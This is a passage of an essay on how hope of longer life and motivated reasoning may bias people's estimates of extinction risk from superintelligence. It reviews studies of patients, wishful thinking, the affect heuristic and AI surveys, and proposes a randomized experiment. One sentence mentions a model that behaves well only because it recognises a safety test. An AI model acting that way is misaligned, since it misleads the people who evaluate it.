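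People can also express a hope without believing it is likely to come true. One of Silvestri's patients would have accepted chemotherapy for one extra week of life because he didn't want to miss the chance, however remote, that somebody would discover a cure for lung cancer that week. His reasoning is coherent if he valued that chance more than a week without side effects, and it doesn't require him to exaggerate the odds. Many people who now hope to live until superintelligence arrives reason in much the same way.

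Even realistic hope can harm a person if it changes what they do. *Cost-effectiveness, pharmaceutical pricing and the value flower*, a 2026 paper on how health systems should count hope, gives the example of a patient called Liza. Because she has some hope of a cure, she begins a long medical degree and spends less time with her friends and family. When she learns that she will die soon, she may regret this, even if her estimate of the odds was accurate all along. The paper uses her case to argue that hope can leave someone worse off overall, so a health system that counts only the pleasant feeling would overstate hope's value.

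To isolate how wishes affect beliefs, researchers would need to compare people with the same information but different stakes. Such comparisons are rarely possible among patients, because the sickest usually know the most about their disease, have spoken to the most doctors and also want a cure the most.

### Getting one's own lifespan wrong

The HIV patients' beliefs about their life expectancy also affect how much they think they would be risking. Suppose a man has 30 years left on his current medication, and a cure would add nothing to that. If he knows this, he has no reason to risk death for a longer life. If he wrongly believes he has only 20 years without the cure and 30 with it, his break-even risk of death is 33%. His reasoning would be sound, but he would be accepting up to a one-in-three chance of death to gain years he already had.

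Ines could make the same mistake before her diagnosis. If she thought she had only 8 years left instead of 14, her break-even risk would double to 60%. Even with excellent judgement about AI, she could take a terrible bet because she was wrong about her own health. People who argue about the probability of catastrophe rarely check each other's estimates of how long they will live, but someone who wants to take the bet can justify it as easily by being more pessimistic about their health as by being more optimistic about AI.

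How much people save is a partial check on whether they expect to die early. Someone who expects to die at 75 has little reason to save for their eighties. If Ines tells her friends that she'll be dead in 8 years but plans her pension to last for 20, she probably doesn't quite believe the shorter figure. But she might just be careful, because running out of money at 85 is much worse than dying with some left over.

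### Risking other people's lives

All of these patients would have risked only their own lives, and with their consent, but medicine still limits such risks. The HIV interviewers concluded that patients' preferences should count for a lot in risky research, but they did not conclude that people should be free to join studies "sure to kill them", according to Medical Xpress.

The people who approve trials accept much less risk than some of the volunteers. *'Well, It's the Risk of the Unknown… Right?'* describes interviews with patients, researchers and policy specialists about HIV cure studies. Some patients set no upper limit on acceptable risk. One policy specialist thought that very serious harm to more than 2% or 3% of participants would probably be too much. Regulators may be cautious partly because they could be blamed, but they also have to consider volunteers who understand the danger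 less well than the boldest ones do.

A developer who launches superintelligence is more like the regulator than the patient, because nearly all the lives at risk belong to other people. A dying developer could sincerely accept a 60% risk for themselves, and a patient's willingness to accept the same risk might make it seem normal, but neither gives a healthy 20-year-old a reason to accept it. The example of the HIV volunteers doesn't justify the developer's choice either, because they offered to sacrifice only what was their own.

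Developers might say that they are acting for the sick and the old, who can't wait. But even close relatives find it hard to predict what such people would choose. Tsevat and colleagues asked the chosen decision-makers of about 300 patients, mostly husbands, wives and adult children, how much of twelve months of life the patients would give up for good health. On average, they guessed more than the patients would give up. The average error was small, but a fifth of them were wrong by three months or more. If a daughter can misjudge how much her 84-year-old parent values a month in hospital, a technology company should be wary of guessing what the 170,000 people who die each day would risk.

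An old head of state deciding whether to start a war is a closer comparison than a patient, because most of the deaths would be other people's. It's unclear which way the dead-anyway effect would push a selfish leader of 80, who has fewer years to lose if the war goes badly but also fewer to enjoy a victory. Successful superintelligence could give the leader many more years, which makes it more tempting to an old person in power than most wars would be.

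Pratt and Zeckhauser considered a milder version of this problem in public spending. A person with a fatal disease may rationally spend almost everything on a small chance of a cure, because the money will probably be useless to them otherwise. They argue that a government shouldn't spend at the same rate on that person's behalf, since it raises the money from people who are likely to live and have other uses for it. They suggest that it spend what people would choose before knowing how rich they would be or how much danger they would face.

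The same standard can apply to years of life. Someone with an equal chance of being anyone now alive would have to weight everyone's remaining years equally, as the person-affecting view does. Under this standard, even the selfish 80-year-old man would have to lower his limit from 26% to about 7%.

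## How wanting an outcome changes its estimated probability

Paul found real weak points in the pessimistic papers and changed his mind, as a careful reader should. His estimate of the catastrophe probability fell from 40% to 20%, and he never decided to deceive himself. In Kunda's account, motivated reasoning usually feels like this. People who want a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept it only if they succeed. They don't notice that the same effort might have produced an equally good case for the opposite view.

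### Searching, checking and stopping

A wish can affect which evidence comes to mind. Kunda describes experiments that led some students to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion as desirable. The first group recalled introverted episodes from their own lives sooner and more often than the second did. But what students already knew about themselves limited the effect. Extraverts who had reason to prefer introversion rated themselves as less extraverted than other extraverts did, but still as extraverts.

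The wording of a question also affects which evidence people look for, because they mostly seek examples that fit the idea they are testing. Someone who asks whether AI could cure ageing will find promising drugs and enthusiastic biologists, but will find failed trials if they ask what might prevent a cure.

People judge evidence more critically when they dislike its conclusion. In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than those who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the danger as mild. So it is unlikely that heavy consumers were sceptical simply because they knew more about caffeine.

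People can reject an unwelcome conclusion more easily when criticisms of it are already available. Kunda also describes an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, who showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment one study finding that it deterred crime and another finding that it didn't. After seeing a single study's conclusion, both sides moved towards it. After the researchers supplied criticisms and replies, people judged the study they disliked more harshly, and the two sides ended up further apart. Anyone can find criticisms of nearly every argument about AI in a few minutes, so a reader who wants to reject a conclusion rarely has to think of objections.

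People stop checking an answer sooner when they like it. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) describes an experiment in which people took a test for a fictitious enzyme deficiency. Those who thought the result was bad news took longer to decide that the test had finished, repeated it more often and trusted it less than those who thought the deficiency was harmless.

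Stopping early can mislead someone even if they judge each piece of evidence fairly. Suppose an honest reading of the AI literature is equally likely to leave Paul reassured or alarmed. If he stops once he feels reassured and otherwise starts again, up to three readings in all, he has a seven in eight chance of ending up reassured.

### Why AI leaves so much room

Kunda gives another example from sport, in which fans of a losing team lost faith in it unless someone reminded them of a fluke that might have decided the game. The fans needed an excuse to stay hopeful, and both sides of the AI debate have many available. An optimist can blame the artificial set-up when a model misbehaves in a safety test, while a pessimist can suspect that a model that behaves well recognised the test.

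Wanting an outcome seems to bias people's estimates less when they have no evidence than when they have a lot of ambiguous evidence. In several experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to date or work with someone liked that person more. The effect disappeared among white men expecting to date a white woman when all they knew about her was a few preferences in things like food and colours. Krizan and Windschitl describe a similar result from a dot-estimation contest in which participants would win $15 if a particular competitor won. The prize didn't raise their estimate of that competitor's chances until they learned who had won the first of the ten rounds, which gave them something to interpret.

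People also restrain their hopes when they expect to find out whether they were right, because they don't want to be wrong and disappointed. This restraint is weak when they estimate the probability of catastrophe. If a launch kills everyone, nobody will be alive to learn of the mistake. If it doesn't, the survivors will learn little about what the odds were. For example, someone who thought beforehand that the true probability was equally likely to be 20% or 40% should, after surviving, be only 57% confident that it was 20%.

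Even regular feedback may not correct overoptimism. In *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) found that football fans who predicted results over a season were as optimistic after four months as after four weeks. Experience can help people tell likely wins from unlikely ones but still leave them too hopeful about both.

### What a false belief costs its owner

In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) present an economic model of the trade-off between comforting and accurate beliefs. They assume that people hold the beliefs that maximize their average well-being over time, which depends on both what they expect and what they eventually get. In the model, a little false optimism usually raises well-being, because people enjoy looking forward to a good outcome and lose little from slightly wrong decisions.

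The model limits what people can believe. They can overestimate the chance that their lottery ticket will win, for example, but can't expect to win without a ticket. Brunnermeier and Parker treat the bias as subconscious.

Suppose a launch will almost certainly go ahead, and there is a one-in-ten-million chance that Paul's vote will decide whether it does. At his honest estimate of 40%, he expects 12 years of life from a launch. At 20%, he expects 16. Let what he expects count for a tenth of his well-being and what he gets for nine tenths:

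- Honest belief: 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 12 = 12 years
- Hopeful belief: 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.4 years

The false belief is worth nearly five months of life to him. It also leads him to vote for a launch that gives him 12 years of life instead of 14. Multiplying that two-year loss by one in ten million gives an expected loss of about six seconds.

If ten million people in Paul's position made the same trade and their votes decided the matter, each would lose two years on average for hope worth five months.

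If Paul alone made the decision, he would do better to stay honest. Refusing gives him 14 years, while launching in the belief that there is no risk gives him 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 12, or 12.8, when anticipation counts for a tenth of his well-being. If it counted for more than a quarter, he would do better in the model to delude himself and launch. It would count for half in a version with one period of looking forward and one of living with the result. High stakes therefore don't guarantee realistic beliefs, even in a model where beliefs respond to stakes.

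The six-second figure accounts only for his vote. If Paul also stops saving for old age, or skips a cancer screening because he expects AI to cure everything soon, his optimism could shorten his life by years.

### Honest people who disagree

If a survey found that supporters of the bet gave much lower catastrophe probabilities than opponents, that would be poor evidence of wishful thinking among the supporters. Krizan and Windschitl cite a finding that in the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win and 73% of Hoover's expected Hoover to win. Their wishes may have shaped their forecasts, but the two groups may also have known different things about the candidates, and some voters may have backed whoever they thought would win.

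Supporters of the bet will look optimistic even if nobody is biased. Suppose five people have read different papers and estimate the probability of catastrophe at 10%, 20%, 40%, 50% and 80%. Each accepts the bet only if their estimate is below 30%, so only the first two accept. The average estimate is 15% among those who accept and 57% among those who refuse. If the true probability is 40%, the supporters' average is far too low and the opponents' is too high, although no one's wishes affected their estimate. The same sorting probably happens when people choose whether to work for an AI company.

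Uneven scrutiny can be honest. Someone with good reasons to think AI is safe should check evidence that it isn't more carefully than evidence that it is, just as a physicist would check a perpetual motion machine more carefully than a new kind of battery. Lasting disagreement doesn't prove that someone is biased either. Robert Aumann proved that rational people can't knowingly continue to disagree, but only if they started with the same probabilities. People who come to the subject from machine learning, medicine and philosophy generally start with different ones.

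Experimenters can get around these problems by deciding at random who will want what.

### Cards, beads and share prices

In 1951, Marks asked children, before they drew from packs of cards, whether they expected a picture card. When only a tenth of the cards were pictures, almost half of the children expected one if it would win them a point, but none did if it would lose them a point. The effect was much smaller when another researcher repeated the experiment with students, who expected a marked card 61% of the time when it won points and 48% when it lost them.

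Krizan and Windschitl combined 12 samples from such experiments, totaling 841 adults. Wanting an outcome raised the odds of predicting it by a factor of 2.26, which is about the change from predicting it 40% of the time to 60%. But across nine samples in which people gave a probability or a level of confidence instead, the average effect was almost exactly zero.

One explanation is that people use their wishes to break ties. If half the cards are marked, both guesses are equally good, so a person may as well guess the outcome they want, even while knowing that the chance is 50%. If this is right, many of the experiments that seemed to show wishful thinking showed only how people guess when the evidence favors neither answer.

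*The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (Bar-Hillel and Budescu, 1995) tested directly whether wanting an outcome raises its estimated probability. In four experiments, people saw a grid or a jar of beads in two colours and estimated the chance of drawing a given colour at random. Their estimates were no higher when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money. In later experiments, people judged contests such as two firms bidding for a contract. Imagining that they owned shares in one firm made no difference, but the chance to win a ticket for a $75 lottery raised their estimates slightly. When the ticket depended on how far the Dow Jones index moved in a week, the effect disappeared. That experiment also offered $20 for the most accurate estimate, which may have suppressed the effect.

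These results are a reason to hesitate before attributing an AI forecast to wishful thinking, but they don't settle the matter, because people can't calculate odds from the literature on AI risk as they can from the contents of a jar of beads. In the few experiments on less mechanical events, Krizan and Windschitl found a small average effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation. For example, people who had just joined one of two arbitrary darts teams rated their own team's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the other team's members did.

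Nearly all of these experiments also offered people small prizes, and nobody is very frightened of not winning a lottery ticket.

### Electric shocks and lost money

In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues tested whether fear has a stronger effect than hope. In their first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. If it tilted in one of those directions, there was a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within the next eight seconds. Their answers had no effect on the shock, so they had no practical reason to get the direction wrong.

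Participants identified a pattern's direction correctly 72.3% of the time when it was harmless and 68.6% of the time when it was linked to a shock. The direction linked to the shock changed during the experiment, so a general tendency to see left or right can't explain the gap. Different information can't explain it either, because every participant saw both kinds of pattern. Later experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money.

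| Threat | Task | People | Bonus for accuracy | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | One tilted pattern | 60 | €1 or €20 | 4 points |
| Losing £0.10 or £5 | One tilted pattern | 221 | £0.10 or £8 | 17 points |
| Losing £1 | Eight tilted patterns in a row | 426 | £0.05 or £10 | 4 points |
| Losing £1 | More red dots or more blue | 407 | £0.05 or £10 | 8 points |
| Losing £0.50 | One tilted pattern | 300 | £1 | 14 points |
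| Missing a gain of £0.50 | One tilted pattern | 300 | £1 | −5 points |

The last two rows come from one experiment, in which both groups could end up with the same amounts of money. People who thought of the money as something to lose were too optimistic, while those who thought of it as something to gain were slightly too pessimistic. This may help explain why earlier researchers, who mostly offered gains, found so little wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that the pessimism was a kind of insurance, since people who correctly reported seeing no winning pattern could still collect the accuracy bonus. Predicting that AI will kill everyone offers no such insurance, because the person would be dead if the prediction came true.

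The distortion was modest. Across the first four experiments, accuracy averaged 78.1% for harmless patterns and 69.8% for threatening ones. At those rates, if both kinds appeared equally often, people would have reported the harmless one about 54% of the time instead of 50%. Paul's estimate moved much more, by 20 percentage points, but he also had a month to think about it.

To predict what should make the gap larger or smaller, Engelmann and colleagues used a model similar to Brunnermeier and Parker's. In it, the gap is:

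*W* = 2σ*qZ* / (*M* + 2λ)

Here σ is how much dread matters to the person, *q* is the chance that a dangerous pattern brings a shock, *Z* is how bad the shock is, and *M* is the prize for accuracy. The term λ is how hard it is to believe something against the evidence, and it is larger when the evidence is clear.

As predicted, all of the first four experiments showed a larger gap when the evidence was more ambiguous. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 2 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 for the hardest ones.

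The predictions about stakes did not hold up. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious but didn't significantly widen the gap. Raising the accuracy bonus, by as much as 200 times, didn't significantly narrow it. People took longer over their answers and said they concentrated harder, so they had noticed the money. Kunda had suspected that people with more to lose from a mistake might work harder to justify what they wanted to believe, but larger bonuses didn't significantly widen the gap either. Engelmann and colleagues also cite a study in which paying football fans up to $50 for accuracy didn't correct their optimism about their own team.

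Bonuses did help when people could use the extra effort to get better evidence. In the dot task, they had up to 40 seconds, enough time to count. Those who said they sometimes counted showed a smaller gap when the bonus was high. The 9% who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant gap. The 53% who never counted were about as biased with a high bonus as with a low one. People chose whether to count, so the counters may have been different from the start, but the result makes sense because counting the dots leaves little doubt about the answer.

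Engelmann and colleagues therefore revised their model so that people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit set by the evidence, but not beyond it. If that is right, my six-second calculation would matter less than it seems to, and giving Paul the deciding vote would not make him more honest.

An £8 bonus is worth far less than two years of life, so this doesn't prove that larger stakes would also fail to reduce wishful thinking. But it suggests that responsibility alone won't correct the wishful thinking of a developer who has no better evidence than anyone else. Nobody has found a way to check the overall probability of catastrophe directly, though this is sometimes possible for narrower questions, such as whether a particular drug worked in a trial.

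### Illness and infection outside the laboratory

In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2011) studied about 1,000 Americans at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that reduces healthy life expectancy to about 50. Many people at risk refuse an accurate test for the disease. CNN (2016) reported that only 7 to 10% of people who know they are at risk get tested.

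The untested people greatly underestimated their risk of having the disease, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2012). They also made decisions about children, savings and work as though they didn't have it, while people who knew they had it decided quite differently. People who were realistic about their uncertainty would presumably make plans somewhere in between. Oster and colleagues argue that Brunnermeier and Parker's model explains this pattern, because avoiding the test lets people stay hopeful, even though they then plan for a life they may not get.

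The stakes are closer to those of the AI bet than the stakes in laboratory experiments are, but the evidence that motive caused the optimism is weaker. Engelmann and colleagues point out that the study didn't vary people's reasons for being hopeful, so it can't show that a wish made them optimistic. The illness might also contribute, since it can reduce people's awareness of their own symptoms, as *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* discusses.

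*Motivated Optimism and Workplace Risk* (Orhun, Cohn and Raymond, 2024) comes closer than most of the studies of patients to comparing people with similar information and different stakes. It used a May 2020 survey of American employees who were at home and had no choice about going back to work. The survey covered more than 3,800 people, according to the University of Michigan School of Information. Employees due back sooner thought they were less likely to catch COVID-19 at work, and more likely to catch it at home, than those due back later did, so going back seemed to add less danger. These differences were larger among people who were more likely to become severely ill if infected.

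Employers may have told the people returning first more about masks and ventilation. That could explain optimism about the workplace, but it doesn't easily explain pessimism about home, or why the most vulnerable people showed the largest differences. These findings are probably the best field evidence that people play down a danger they can't avoid. Most people are in a similar position with AI, since they can't stop a launch.

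### Which way a fear of death pushes

Someone who is afraid of dying of old age has a motive to believe that AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and will soon bring major cures. Cancer patients who overestimate their chemotherapy's chance of curing them may be doing something similar. But a catastrophe could also kill people, so even a healthy 30-year-old who would refuse the bet on AI would find it more comforting to believe the risk is 5% than 40%.

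Young people may even have the stronger motive to play down the danger. If a launch is coming anyway and brings no cures, lowering the probability of catastrophe from 40% to 20% adds 12 expected years for someone with 60 years left, and less than two for someone with 9. An 80-year-old gets more comfort from believing in the cures. So if bias grew with the stakes, young people would be too hopeful about safety and old people too hopeful about medicine. The laboratory results give some reason to doubt that it does, because larger losses didn't significantly increase the bias.

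Fear can also make people more pessimistic. Krizan and Windschitl describe research on "bracing for loss", in which people lower their expectations to protect themselves from disappointment. Students were more pessimistic about testing positive for a fictitious enzyme deficiency when they believed it was severe, and students short of money were more pessimistic about receiving an unexpected university bill. This pessimism tends to grow as the result gets closer, whereas the returning workers became more optimistic as their date approached, perhaps because the students were waiting for a definite answer and the workers were facing a danger that might never give them one. AI looks more like the workers' case, though a patient who has already seen several promised cures fail might brace for another disappointment.

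Strongly wanting an outcome can also focus a person's attention on it, which can raise or lower their estimate of its chances. In an experiment by Krizan and Windschitl, people earned more if their teammate won a trivia contest. They were too optimistic about the teammate's chances on easy topics and too pessimistic on hard ones, apparently because they forgot that the opponent faced the same questions. A dying person who thinks constantly about whether AI could cure them may therefore become more or less hopeful, depending on how strong the evidence looks.

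People are also motivated to justify their own choices. Kunda reviews experiments in which people who had freely done something they might regret changed their attitudes to make it seem more reasonable. An engineer who has joined an AI company has a motive to think the risk is small, and a campaigner who has given up a career to warn about extinction has a motive to think it is large. Someone who has decided to refuse the bet would also like the cures to be unlikely, because refusing would then mean giving up very little.

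Engelmann and colleagues found that people differed consistently in how hopeful they were, and that some leaned towards the threatening answer. Paul looked for mistakes in the pessimistic papers because he was afraid of dying. Another 70-year-old with the same fear might have checked the reassuring papers instead, and found mistakes there too.

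## How people judge the risks of technologies they hope to gain from

Paul lowered his estimate by finding fault with the papers that frightened him. Someone who never read those papers might still come to think AI is safer because its promised cures appeal to them. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people who see a technology as beneficial also tend to see it as safe.

The pattern is odd because risk and benefit more often rise together in reality. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, point out that a very useful activity may be dangerous or safe, but societies rarely tolerate one that is both dangerous and useless. Superintelligence is probably an extreme case of risk and benefit rising together. If curing ageing takes the same broad scientific ability that people fear in AI, a person who believes AI will deliver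 the cures should, if anything, be more worried about it.

Someone who thinks engineers will learn to control AI well has good reason to expect both more cures and less danger. So if a survey found that people who expect large benefits from AI also think catastrophe is unlikely, that wouldn't by itself show bias.

### One feeling behind two judgements

Finucane and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Alhakami and Slovic in which people who liked a technology overall rated its benefits high and its risks low, and people who disliked it did the reverse. This suggested that people base both judgements on their general feeling about the technology, a mental shortcut that Finucane and colleagues call the affect heuristic. But Alhakami and Slovic couldn't rule out that people asked about risk were subtracting the benefits in their heads and reporting the net risk.

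That subtraction takes thought, so if people were doing it, time pressure should weaken the inverse relationship between rated risk and rated benefit. Finucane and colleagues tested this by asking 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies, giving about half of them only 5.2 seconds per rating. The relationship was stronger under time pressure, with an average correlation of −0.37, compared with −0.12 without it. For alcohol, the correlations were −0.71 and +0.07. But the sample was small, and the difference between the groups was only borderline significant when the researchers compared the ratings within each person.

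Their second experiment tested whether changing people's view of a technology's risks also changes their view of its benefits, and vice versa. They gave 213 students in Oregon short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, each covering either risks or benefits. A paragraph about nuclear power's good safety record lowered the average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. It also raised the average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although it mentioned no benefits. Individual responses were much less predictable than the averages. The text shifted the intended judgement in only half of the trials, and in those, the other judgement moved the predicted way 45% of the time and the opposite way 23% of the time.

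In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows how people's ratings of whichever the text didn't mention, risk or benefit, changed on the ten-point scale.

| What people read | Average change in the other judgement |
|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit fell by 1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit rose by 0.74 |
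| The benefit is high | Risk fell by 0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk fell by 0.14 |

The third row matters most for AI. If people judge superintelligence the way they judged nuclear power, a vivid account of the cures it could bring will make it seem safer to people who have learned nothing about its safety. The last row goes against the theory, which predicted a rise in perceived risk, so a person who loses faith in the cures may not become more afraid of AI. The first row suggests that someone who becomes frightened of AI may also dismiss its medical benefits and end up too cautious by their own standards.

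Neither team showed that feelings produced these changes. Efendic and colleagues say a more cognitive explanation remains possible, in which people simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". A rating out of ten is also much vaguer than a probability of extinction, so nobody can convert the 0.62 into percentage points of extinction risk.

The affect heuristic also differs from wishful thinking in that it doesn't require people to expect a personal benefit. The students rated benefits to society as a whole. A healthy 25-year-old who admires AI could therefore underestimate its dangers, while a dying patient who detests technology companies might not. But the heuristic would especially suit someone who wants to take the bet, because liking AI could both lower their estimate of the probability of catastrophe and raise their estimate of the chance of a long life.

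### Thinking oneself luckier than average

In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates'. On average, they thought they were more likely to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. Students can't, on average, have better chances than the average student, so this looked like a bias, and hundreds of later researchers treated it as one.

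Harris and Hahn (2011), in a critique also called *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, showed that unbiased people can produce the same result. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, give the example of lung cancer, which about 6% of people in Britain get. Suppose everyone knew their own future and rated their risk on the usual scale, from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely). The 6% who will get cancer would answer +3, and the other 94% might answer −1. The average would be −0.76, which a researcher would read as optimism even though every answer was correct. For the average to be zero, the 6% would have to choose a number nearly 16 times as far from zero as everyone else's, but the scale stops at 3.

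A finer scale wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because people tend to overestimate how common rare events are. Suppose 5% of people will get a disease but everyone believes 10% will, and each person has taken a test for it that is right 80% of the time. If they all combine their test result with the 10% figure correctly, their estimates of their own risk average about 9.2%. They look optimistic because this is below the 10% they give for the average person, but it is still above the true average of 5%.

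Rare good events can separate the two explanations. Real optimists should think they are especially likely to experience such events, whereas the statistical problem makes people look pessimistic about them. Weinstein's good events included owning a home and living past eighty, which aren't rare, so they couldn't separate the explanations. In five studies that controlled for these problems, Harris and colleagues found no optimism. In two of them, people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones. These results undermine the evidence from Weinstein's method, but not the evidence from experiments that use other methods, such as the ones with electric shocks.

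Even if the bias were real, it would have little to do with the probability of catastrophe, because it concerns a person's own luck and a catastrophic launch would kill everyone. It could make people more cautious about the bet by raising their estimates of how long they will live without it. If Ines, before her diagnosis, optimistically expected 18 more years instead of 14, her break-even risk would fall from 30% to 10%. Optimism about being among the first to get the cures would raise it again.

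### When the same facts divide people

People also judge a technology by how well it fits their idea of a good society. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues call this cultural cognition. They measure people's values on two scales. One runs from individualists, who want to leave people and markets alone, to communitarians, who are more suspicious of self-interest. The other runs from hierarchs, who tend to defend established authority, to egalitarians, who resent inequality.

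*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) reports a survey of about 1,850 Americans in December 2006, when most Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. About 1,500 read only a neutral definition. The rest also read one paragraph on possible benefits and one on possible risks. Everyone then rated whether the benefits or the risks were greater on a four-point scale, where higher scores favoured the benefits.

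Among people who read only the definition, hierarchical individualists averaged 2.65 and egalitarian communitarians 2.73, nearly the same. Among those who read the balanced paragraphs, the averages were 2.81 and 2.57. Each group apparently found something in the paragraphs to agree with. The gap is only a quarter of a point, but it came from reading two paragraphs about a subject in which few people had any stake.

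Braman and colleagues also found that people who already knew something about nanotechnology were far keener on it. Of those who read only the definition, 81% of the familiar group thought the benefits outweighed the risks, against 47% of the unfamiliar group. This is probably because people who already liked new technology had read about it, rather than because knowledge reassured them, since the balanced paragraphs didn't make unfamiliar readers keener on average.

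The same doubt applies to a finding about AI that points the other way. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the problem may have alarmed the others, or they may have read about it because they were already alarmed.

In Kahan's best-known study, *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2013), he, Peters and colleagues showed people a table of results about gun control. The most numerate people were the most politically divided over what the table showed. Bénabou and Tirole cited this kind of experiment as evidence that reasoning ability can make bias worse on charged questions.

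It now looks doubtful that numerical ability makes motivated reasoning worse. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tested this on 2,355 Americans, with five political topics and the correct answer assigned at random. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read a data table correctly when the answer suited their politics. But numerate people did better whether or not they liked the answer, and their bias was about the same size as everyone else's. A mathematically gifted person who hopes AI will save them is therefore probably about as biased in judging the evidence as anyone else with the same hope.

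### What surveys about AI have measured

Some answers about AI seem to come from one general feeling. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), Americans rated whether future AI would be good or bad for jobs, healthcare, public safety, education and quality of life. The five answers had a reliability score (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.92, which implies an average correlation of about 0.7 between pairs of answers. AI could easily be good for healthcare and bad for jobs, but few people seem to have answered that way. Some respondents may just have given similar ratings to a row of similar questions.

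The same researchers asked whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, on a single scale. This common question is poorly suited to studying the bet, because someone who expects AI either to cure ageing or to kill everyone could give the same answer as someone who expects it to do very little. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, avoids this problem by measuring perceived benefits and perceived risks separately, so a person can rate both high. Anyone who takes the bet on superintelligence while believing the danger is considerable should do so.

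The balance also varies with the task. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) describes a representative German survey by Brauner and colleagues covering 71 uses of AI. Respondents thought that letting AI decide legal cases would be very risky and benefit society little. This fits the usual pattern, but a result for one use out of 71 is weak evidence about medicine.

The closest evidence on health comes from *LLMs for health* (2026), which concerns AI chatbots. People perceived greater benefits if they had used chatbots before, trusted institutions more, or were more inclined to look up information about a medical condition. Educated and left-leaning people perceived greater risks, as did those who would ask a hospital specialist as many questions as possible. Looking up a condition and questioning a specialist both sound like habits of a worried patient, but they went with different views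 of chatbots. These findings don't concern extinction, and people who want information about an illness don't necessarily have one.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and causes, and rarely about present facts. Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks controlling superintelligence is impossible in the long run, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They differ over how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure.

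People's wishes can easily influence their forecasts and causal claims about AI, so a dispute over these may still depend partly on what people want. A guest who longed to live to 200 could argue about forecasts like everyone else and would hardly need to mention that wish. Koçak and colleagues found that speakers left 43% of their value judgements unstated, but make no claim about why people argue as they do.

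None of these studies isolates the effect of how long people expect to live, or of hoping that AI will lengthen their lives. They also don't settle whether older people, sick people or parents estimate the probability of catastrophe differently from everyone else. Even if a survey found such a difference, it would be hard to interpret, because those groups also differ in politics, education and familiarity with AI.

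### The missing experiment

Random assignment would avoid that problem. All participants would read the same description of superintelligence, with the same arguments about whether anyone could control it. One group would then read that it would probably cure ageing within ten years, with a treatment that works for adults of any age. A second group would read the same prediction, except that the treatment works only if given before birth, so it would come too late for anyone now alive. A third group would read nothing about ageing.

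The second group controls for the affect heuristic. If researchers compared only the first and third groups, a lower risk estimate in the first might only mean that a cure for ageing makes AI sound good. The first two groups both read about a wonderful benefit to humanity, but only the first can hope to live longer. The two benefits aren't perfectly matched. Rejuvenating an adult may be harder than protecting an embryo, so some readers might infer that the first AI is more powerful and therefore more dangerous. That would raise their risk estimates and partly hide any wishful thinking.

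Each person would then answer two questions, in random order. What is the probability that launching this system would kill everyone? What is the highest probability at which you would still want it launched? The table shows how the first group should differ from the second.

| What the hope of a cure changes | Estimated catastrophe probability | Highest risk accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Only what people have to gain | Same | Higher |
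| Only what they believe about the danger | Lower | Same |
| Both | Lower | Higher |

Ines, after her diagnosis, belongs in the first row, and Paul belongs in the second. Support for a launch would be higher in all three cases, so a survey that measured only support couldn't distinguish them.

Researchers should record participants' age, health, expected remaining years, children and political values before participants read anything. Among selfish people who discount the future, the risk they accept should rise most for the old. Estimates of how large the risk is shouldn't change with age.

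The experiment would have to be fairly large. Estimates of the catastrophe probability vary widely. If their standard deviation is 30 percentage points, researchers would need about 565 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between them. If answering one question influenced answers to the other, researchers could use only each person's first answer and would need about 3,400 people in all. Testing whether the effect differs between old and young would take roughly four times as many, even if that difference were as large as the effect itself.

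Questioning the same people before and after they read about the cure would cost less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a similar survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. But Braman and colleagues used separate groups, because people who answer the same question twice may change their answer to seem open-minded.

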